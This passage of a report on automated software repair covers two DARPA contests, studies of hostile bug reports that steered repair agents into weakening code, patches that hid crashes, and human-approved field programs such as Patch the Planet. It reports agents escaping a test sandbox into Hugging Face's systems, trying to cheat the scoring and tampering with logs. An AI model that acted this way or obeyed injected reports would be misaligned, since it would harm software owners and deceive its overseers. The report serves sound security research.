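These checks protected the machine that ran a patch but did not include a review of the patch itself. Several teams' patches contained back doors, yet the organizers correctly reported that nobody had tried to subvert the infrastructure. An owner who let a machine install its own repairs would need to check for both back doors in the patches and attacks on the infrastructure.

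### What the 2025 contest left out

In 2025, no team attacked another team's patches. The teams made their proofs to trigger flaws in the original code, whereas in 2016 a rival could make one to get around a particular patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could let systems attack each other's patches.

Zhang and colleagues also describe no attempt to plant misleading text for the language models to read. The closest thing was false warnings from other analysis tools, which were not meant to make a system write a harmful patch.

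In ordinary use, attackers can write some of what a repair system reads. Anyone can report a bug to most open-source projects, and an outsider may have written the code change the system examines. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on both as text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a bug report, a problem known as prompt injection. A hostile report can also mislead the system without hidden instructions, by presenting a harmful change as a sensible request.

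### Repair agents and hostile bug reports

Two studies tested this on agents that repair software from written bug reports. Both found that the agents often did what the attacker wanted.

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) gave 51 hostile bug reports to SWE-agent, one of the open-source tools in Team Atlanta's contest system. Some reports aimed to waste resources or reviewers' time. Others asked for changes that would weaken the program, for example by claiming that an earlier security fix had broken something and should be undone. SWE-agent produced a patch that served the attacker's purpose in 90% of cases.

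Przymus and colleagues then tested defenses. The best filter blocked 47% of incoming reports. Checks on the finished patches worked in 58% of cases but often required a person. Writing the reports took fewer resources than defending against them, since the researchers used a model that can run on a consumer graphics card.

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, ran a larger test with a stricter definition of success. They took reports of 150 real bugs and wrote five hostile versions of each, one for each kind of vulnerability they tested. Each version asked for the original repair but added a request that would introduce a vulnerability. An attack succeeded only if the patch passed the functional tests and contained a working vulnerability.

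On average, 51.7% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers used one simple agent with three different language models, and the average success rate ranged from 48.5% to 54.0% across the models.

The two studies' success rates are not directly comparable. The 90% includes reports that only wasted effort, while the 51.7% counts only vulnerabilities in patches that passed the tests. Trad and colleagues also kept only hostile reports that had already fooled an agent using another model, which probably raised their success rate. A real attacker could select reports the same way, so the rate may still be realistic for a determined attacker. Neither study shows how often such attacks happen in practice, or how well stronger models would resist them.

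Detection was unreliable in the second study too:

| Check in Trad and colleagues' study | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the bug report | 62.3% |
| Conventional analysis tools examine the patch | 39.4% |
| Language model examines the patch | 55.4% |
| Combination of checks on the report and the patch | 65.9% |

Even the combination was wrong about a third of the time. Three of the 2025 contest systems used a language model to judge at least some of their patches. These results are a reason to doubt that such a judge would stop a hostile change, although the contest systems used different models and prompts.

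Unlike the agents in these studies, most of the contest systems usually needed an input that crashed the program before they would write a patch, so a persuasive report alone would not have been enough to get one. But an attacker who knew of a real flaw could supply a crashing input together with misleading text. Neither study tested hostile comments in the source code, which the contest systems would have read while looking for the cause of a crash.

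If such an attack had succeeded in the contest, the automatic checks would probably have missed the added flaw, and the patch would have counted as correct unless a reviewer noticed the flaw.

### Whether hiding a crash counts as gaming the test

A system can also fail its owner without any attacker, by passing a check without repairing the flaw. The 2016 organizers knew that "you get what you measure." They tested their draft rules by imagining teams that did nothing, only attacked, only defended or played at random, and changed the rules when a useless strategy scored well. They did not anticipate the endless loops.

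People found the loopholes in the scoring in 2016, but a system that uses language models might find them itself. Some of the 2025 patches look as if one did. For example, when a flaw made a program loop forever, coding agents often limited the number of iterations instead of fixing the cause.

Such a patch has at least two possible explanations. The model may not have understood the flaw and may have produced the limit as its best attempt at a repair, in which case the patch is a mistake that a weak test failed to catch. It is deliberate gaming only if the model had enough information to recognize that the limit was not a repair, and used it because it would pass the test.

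The evidence fits a mistake better than deliberate faking. The agents tended to hide the symptom when the cause was far from the crash, which is also when a model would have the most trouble understanding the flaw. This isn't conclusive, because a model that could not find the cause would also gain the most from faking a repair. The experts judged the finished patches, and a patch alone rarely shows why a model wrote it.

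Retrying can also produce what looks like deliberate gaming of the test when there is none. Suppose that each attempt to patch a difficult flaw has a 5% chance of producing a correct patch, a 20% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the checks, and a 75% chance of failing. A system that tries once has a 20% chance of ending up with a wrong patch, but one that retries until a patch passes has an 80% chance, because four out of five passing patches are wrong. All seven of the 2025 systems retried failed patches.

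On the published evidence, the patches that hid crashes were most likely mistakes that weak tests let through, and retrying probably made them more common. Deliberate gaming would also leave the owner with software that looks repaired but is not, though it would need a different remedy. Better tests will catch more mistakes, but a system trying to beat the tests may look for ways around the new ones or interfere with the testing itself.

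An incident in July 2026 is much stronger evidence of deliberate gaming. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym when they broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, OpenAI first explained this as an attempt to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, found a broader effort to defeat the scoring. In Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI*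 (2026) describes the break-in as part of the agents' research into the scoring. The investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to search the records, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if that model had lied. Still, the incident adds evidence that agents can study and attack the scoring without a person designing the strategy. The 2016 contest could not have shown this, because its systems could only make moves that people had programmed. The 2025 systems used language models, but the organizers scored what the systems submitted and kept too few records of why the agents acted as they did, so a failed attempt to cheat could have gone unnoticed.

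## What happened when machine-written patches reached real projects

After both contests, developers used the competing teams' tools to find flaws in real software, but they have been much slower to let machines fix them without human approval. In the best-documented field program, engineers check each machine-written fix, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

### Mayhem after 2016

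Right after winning the Cyber Grand Challenge, Mayhem played in DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament against 14 human teams and finished last. The scores combined attack and defense, so they do not show how its patches compared with the human teams' patches.

ForAllSecure later sold Mayhem as a testing service. According to IEEE Spectrum's article on the system, early customers included the US government and companies in aerospace and high technology, and the service mostly pointed out problems, which human experts then fixed. In 2020 the Department of Defense awarded ForAllSecure a contract worth up to $45 million to test military software. So Mayhem was later used mainly to find bugs, although it had installed its own patches in 2016.

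A likely reason is that a flaw is easier to check than a repair. Mayhem could give a customer an input that crashed the program, and the customer could confirm the flaw by running it. No single test can confirm that a patch is safe, because the patch may break something that nobody thinks to test. Many customers also had the source code, so their own programmers could write a cleaner fix than Mayhem could make in machine code.

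### The 2025 systems and their zero-days

When DARPA announced the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, four of the seven finalists had released their systems as open source, and the other three were to follow. DARPA and ARPA-H offered $1.4 million in further prizes to teams that integrated their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

Even with their code published, the systems were hard to use because the teams had built them for the contest's cloud services and for a server that stopped running when the contest ended. Team Atlanta therefore helped develop OSS-CRS, a framework for running the systems, or parts of them, on ordinary machines. After moving its own system, Atlantis, to the framework, the team reported ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. This suggests that Atlantis can find bugs outside the contest, but it provides little evidence about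 the patches.

The systems patched 12 of the 25 zero-days, which could have provided a direct test of the patches. But there seems to be no public count of how many reports and how many patches the maintainers accepted. The two numbers could differ because a maintainer can accept a report and still write a different fix.

### How far Patch the Planet's findings got

Better evidence comes from Patch the Planet, a program that Trail of Bits, the runner-up in 2025, started with OpenAI in June 2026. Its engineers work with OpenAI's Codex and models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber rather than relying on Buttercup, Trail of Bits' contest system. They review the findings before maintainers see them, then develop and test patches with the maintainers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

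In the first week, the engineers worked with 19 projects, including curl and Python. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or decline. Maintainers had already merged 37 of them into their projects' code.

Those 37 included new tests, fuzzing harnesses and features that maintainers had wanted for some time, as well as security fixes, not all of which were machine-written. Trail of Bits (2026) notes in a list of the first week's changes that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote eight of the merged fixes themselves after receiving private reports.

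Later counts come from the program's public dashboard. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, took the October 25 figures below from that dashboard.

| | October 25 | October 29 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 68 | 70 | 72 |
| Potential bugs reported | 1,995 | 2,036 | 2,055 |
| No patch written yet | 1,316 | 1,357 | 1,376 |
| Patch written | 679 | 679 | 679 |
| Patch accepted | 466 | 466 | 472 |
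| Patch awaiting a decision | 213 | 213 | 207 |

On each date, the reports with and without a patch add up to the total number of reports, so the dashboard seems to count reports that have reached each stage rather than separate patches. A single change that resolved ten reports would count as ten patches.

Some of the reports Trail of Bits lists appear to describe the same flaw. A large share are for Scapy, a tool for creating and analyzing network traffic, and dozens of these describe malformed data that stops the same kind of capture. Some have almost the same title, such as two reporting that a short continuation message in the TACACS protocol closes a capture. The list also includes reports that the engineers or maintainers closed after checking them, so 2,055 is not the number of real flaws either.

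Maintainers had accepted fixes for 472 of the 679 reports with a patch, or 70%. The other 207 were still open, so they can't be counted as refusals. The dashboard has no category for refused patches, so refused patches must either drop out of the count or stay in it as open.

Trail of Bits also publishes comments from maintainers, which it selected itself. One said the patches worked and needed only minor changes. Another praised the findings but expected to take a while to get through them all, which shows that even accurate reports create work. Exame points out that after a patch is accepted, the people who run the software still have to install the new version.

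### How Trail of Bits counted regressions

Press reports in October 2026 said that 21 regressions had turned up in more than 130 merged changes. The figures come from *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?*, in which Trail of Bits (2026) reviewed every patch that its engineers had written for the program and maintainers had merged. The review had three steps:

1. An agent examined each patch for possible regressions.
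2. For each one it suspected, it wrote a demonstration and ran it on the code before and after the change.
3. An engineer reviewed the results.

Sixteen of the 21 confirmed regressions broke a function, one made the software slower, and four affected builds or tests. None broke a security protection. At most about 16% of the pull requests caused a confirmed regression, and the share is lower if some caused more than one.

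Trail of Bits defined a regression as a new defect that breaks correct, supported behavior in a way a real user or attacker can reach. In the greeting program, a patch that rejected 14-letter names would be a regression because the program used to accept them, but a patch that still let a 50-letter name overflow would not, because that flaw was already there. The study therefore measures how often patches introduced such defects, but not how often they failed to fix the original flaw.

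In one run, the agent suggested 58 regressions, and the engineers confirmed 21 of them. That count is probably a minimum. Further runs produced more candidates, because agents approach the same patch in different ways. Agents can also miss a regression, and a user may be the first to notice it.

All 21 regressions had passed two human reviews, by the engineer who submitted the patch and the maintainer who merged it. The 16% is therefore an error rate for supervised repair. The rate without supervision would presumably be higher, but it cannot be calculated because the company does not report how many bad patches its engineers or the maintainers rejected.

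Trail of Bits was also assessing its own work, in a program it runs with the company whose models it uses. It published 21 of its own mistakes, which is a reason to take the study seriously, but no outside group appears to have repeated the count. The study did not compare these patches with ones people wrote without AI, so it does not show whether the machines caused more regressions than programmers would have.

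The company responded by publishing two plugins for coding agents. One, patching-bugs, requires what the company calls a three-arm proof. The original program must fail, the patched program must pass, and the program must fail again once the patch is removed. This would expose a useless patch for a flaw like the one in systemd, because the original program would not fail if the check ran the input only once.

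The other plugin, regression-hunt, looks for regressions that a patch introduces. It traces the changed code to the functions that users can reach and reproduces each suspected regression on a running copy of the software. A fresh agent then repeats the demonstration before the plugin decides whether the evidence is sufficient. In the company's test, the plugin raised 25% fewer false alarms than an agent with a one-line instruction to look for regressions, with a margin of 14% to 38%. But it classified some of the known regressions as borderline because it could not gather enough proof. The 21 regressions in the test had also helped shape the plugin's design, so it may do worse on new patches.

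### Who approves patches in current programs

In Patch the Planet, a Trail of Bits engineer and then the project's maintainers must agree to a patch. Google DeepMind described a similar arrangement in October 2025 for its repair agent, CodeMender. DeepMind's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and in six months they had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects.

Anthropic, which runs a security program called Project Glasswing, also advises others to keep experts as the final reviewers of patches "at current model capabilities", which leaves open whether the advice would change with better models. It recommends checking patches by running them rather than reading them. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) relays both recommendations.

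People also kept control in one of the most urgent cases of 2026. The security companies Calif and Wiz used AI models to find critical flaws in the web language PHP. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led the fixes and their release, while OpenAI and others helped with research and coordination.

None of these programs puts a new fix into a running system without someone's approval, and there seems to be no well-documented case of anyone else doing so with machine-written changes to source code. Two common practices come close. Many Linux computers install security updates automatically, but a person has approved each fix first. Companies that filter web traffic add rules to block new attacks without asking each customer, but these rules change what reaches a program, not its code.

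### Whether approval is what slows repair down

The strongest argument for removing human approval of patches is that attackers do not wait while people review them. Speed was already the aim of the Cyber Grand Challenge, and Brumley and ForAllSecure have long expected machines to do the whole job eventually.

The PHP flaws show how large the gap can be. In a timeline that Willison (2026) quotes, Wiz found the first flaw on August 19, 2026. By August 21, it had confirmed that an outsider could use the flaw to run code on sites built with Drupal or WordPress, two popular publishing systems. Wiz reported its findings on August 24, and the next entry, an acknowledgment from PHP, is dated September 21. A month later, attack code was circulating, partly because of a video that someone posted and then deleted.

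Publishing a correct machine-written patch immediately in August could have made things worse, even though two months is a long time to leave such a flaw open. Attackers can study a public fix to find the flaw, then attack sites that have not yet updated. Approval accounted for only part of the delay, because much of the work before the PHP release went into preparing protections to limit that harm.

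A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) cites M-Trends, an annual security report, as finding that attackers now start to use a vulnerability an average of seven days before its patch appears. Quicker approval would help in some of these cases, but in others the defenders probably did not know about the flaw until the attacks began, so they had no patch to approve.

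A second argument for removing approval is the size of the backlog. Most people run older, stable versions of software, and someone has to adapt each new fix to those versions, a job called backporting. In September 2026, Trail of Bits counted 2,006 known vulnerabilities in the 5.10 branch of the Linux kernel that a newer branch had already fixed. The newer 6.18 branch had 337. The company warns that these counts are inexact and don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

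By October 29, its engineers and Codex had helped deliver fixes for 149 vulnerabilities to stable Linux versions. They began with existing fixes that needed no changes but that nobody had added to the older versions. The kernel's maintainers accepted these when asked. The engineers then moved on to fixes that needed adapting, starting with the easiest to check.

A simple backport now takes about 30 minutes of a person's attention and a harder one about three hours, whereas the whole job used to take days. These times exclude regression testing and the maintainers' review. Even so, the machines saved most of the preparation time, while people continued to approve every fix.

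The Patch the Planet dashboard also suggests that approval is not yet the main obstacle. On November 5, 1,376 reports had no patch, while 207 had a patch awaiting a decision. Even if maintainers had accepted every open patch that day, about two-thirds of the reports would still have had no fix, though some may never need one because the list includes rejected reports. This could change as machines write patches faster and maintainers' share of the work grows.

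### What human review catches, and what it misses

The main argument against removing approval is that wrong patches often look right. 1Password bases this argument on the laboratory study in which 26% of patches fixed the flaw cleanly and another 20% fixed it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The rate of clean fixes fell to 15% when the information provided about a flaw's cause was wrong. An unsupervised system that misdiagnoses a flaw also works from wrong information, and nobody is there to correct it.

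The study drew strong objections. Trail of Bits replied that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching and offered data from its consulting work and Patch the Planet instead. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) is much harsher, but several of its points concern the method and refer to passages in 1Password's own paper:

- The models under test graded the patches, and their grades matched those of human reviewers only 65.9% of the time.
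- For one flaw in the Linux kernel, 248 patches contained a known mistake, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them.
- The study had no group of human programmers to compare the models with.

The first two objections make the 26% unreliable, but they do not make unsupervised repair look safer. In the kernel example, the graders missed mistakes, which made the patches look better than they were. Those misses are also a reason to be cautious about using one model to approve another model's work.

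A better argument on the other side is that there is no human error rate to compare with the machines'. According to flyingpenguin, the Linux maintainers' first fix for that flaw contained the same mistake, and they had to correct it in their next change. The maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, and their version let an outsider crash the server. Two examples are too few to show how often people make such mistakes, but without that figure it is hard to judge the error rate of machine-written patches.

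On October 26, 1Password updated its account to say that the limits it set, such as default settings and a cap on costs, may have held the patching tools back. The company says the next question is whether stronger checks would change the results.

Human approval is also inconsistent. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of them unrelated to security. They would have rejected many that had passed automated tests. But they also approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Some rejections of AI-written changes may therefore reflect the reviewer rather than the patch.

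Hyrax (2026), a company blog, raises a different concern about Patch the Planet. The engineers who check the findings all come from one firm, work quickly and use the same family of models that produced the findings. The maintainers are a more independent check because they know what their software is supposed to do, and another test can't easily replace that knowledge.

Maintainers have limited time to review patches. When Team Atlanta tested coding agents in 2026, it ran each combination of agent and model only once because checking the patches by hand took so much effort. Volunteer maintainers face the same work in their spare time, with no research budget. The effort required is a reason to want fewer reviews, but also a reason not to send maintainers patches that nobody has checked.

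When a patch goes wrong, whoever runs the software tends to bear the losses, because open-source licenses usually exclude liability. If a maintainer approved the patch, at least one person has read it and can help undo the harm. If a machine wrote and installed it on its own, the software's owner may first have to find out what changed.

### Reversible fixes, staged release and approval by type of change

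Several proposals would speed up repair without giving up control entirely. The comment on Schneier's post relays suggestions from Anil Madhavapeddy, a developer of the OCaml programming language. They include preparing fixes in private, releasing software continuously, and virtual patching, in which a network service blocks an attack before it reaches the vulnerable program.

The network filters of 2016 were based on virtual patching. An owner can remove a filter in seconds, so filters are good candidates for a machine to install without approval while people work on a proper fix. But as in 2016, attackers may get around a filter, and it may block harmless messages.

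Patches to the program itself can also be reversed, but doing so restores the flaw and doesn't repair the damage a bad patch has already done. If the faulty libavif patch from the expert review had gone into service, every image it converted would have kept its wrong colors even after the patch was removed. Automatic reversal also needs a reliable signal that something is wrong. Mechanical Phish withdrew all its patches in 2016 because of misleading measurements, and a patch that produces wrong output without causing an error may give no signal.

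Staged release limits the damage from a faulty change by installing it on a few machines first. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, made by people, without a staged release. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and CrowdStrike introduced staged release afterwards. A staged release would have exposed the fault within minutes, because the computers stopped working. It would help much less with a patch that breaks a rarely used function, and it leaves the other computers vulnerable until they receive the patch.

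A project could also approve whole types of change in advance. For instance, it might let a machine add missing length checks on its own but require a person to review any change to how users log in. Trail of Bits encourages maintainers to write down how large a fix may be, where it should go and what evidence it needs, but it uses these rules to guide agents, not to replace approval.

To choose types of fix safely, a project would need to know how often each type goes wrong. Missing length and null-pointer checks are natural candidates because they were among the flaws that the two agents repaired correctly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But that list covers only successes, and one of the agents' bad patches was also for a simple overflow. Trail of Bits' published breakdown sorts its 21 regressions by what they broke, not by the type of fix that caused them, so it doesn't give an error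 rate for any type.
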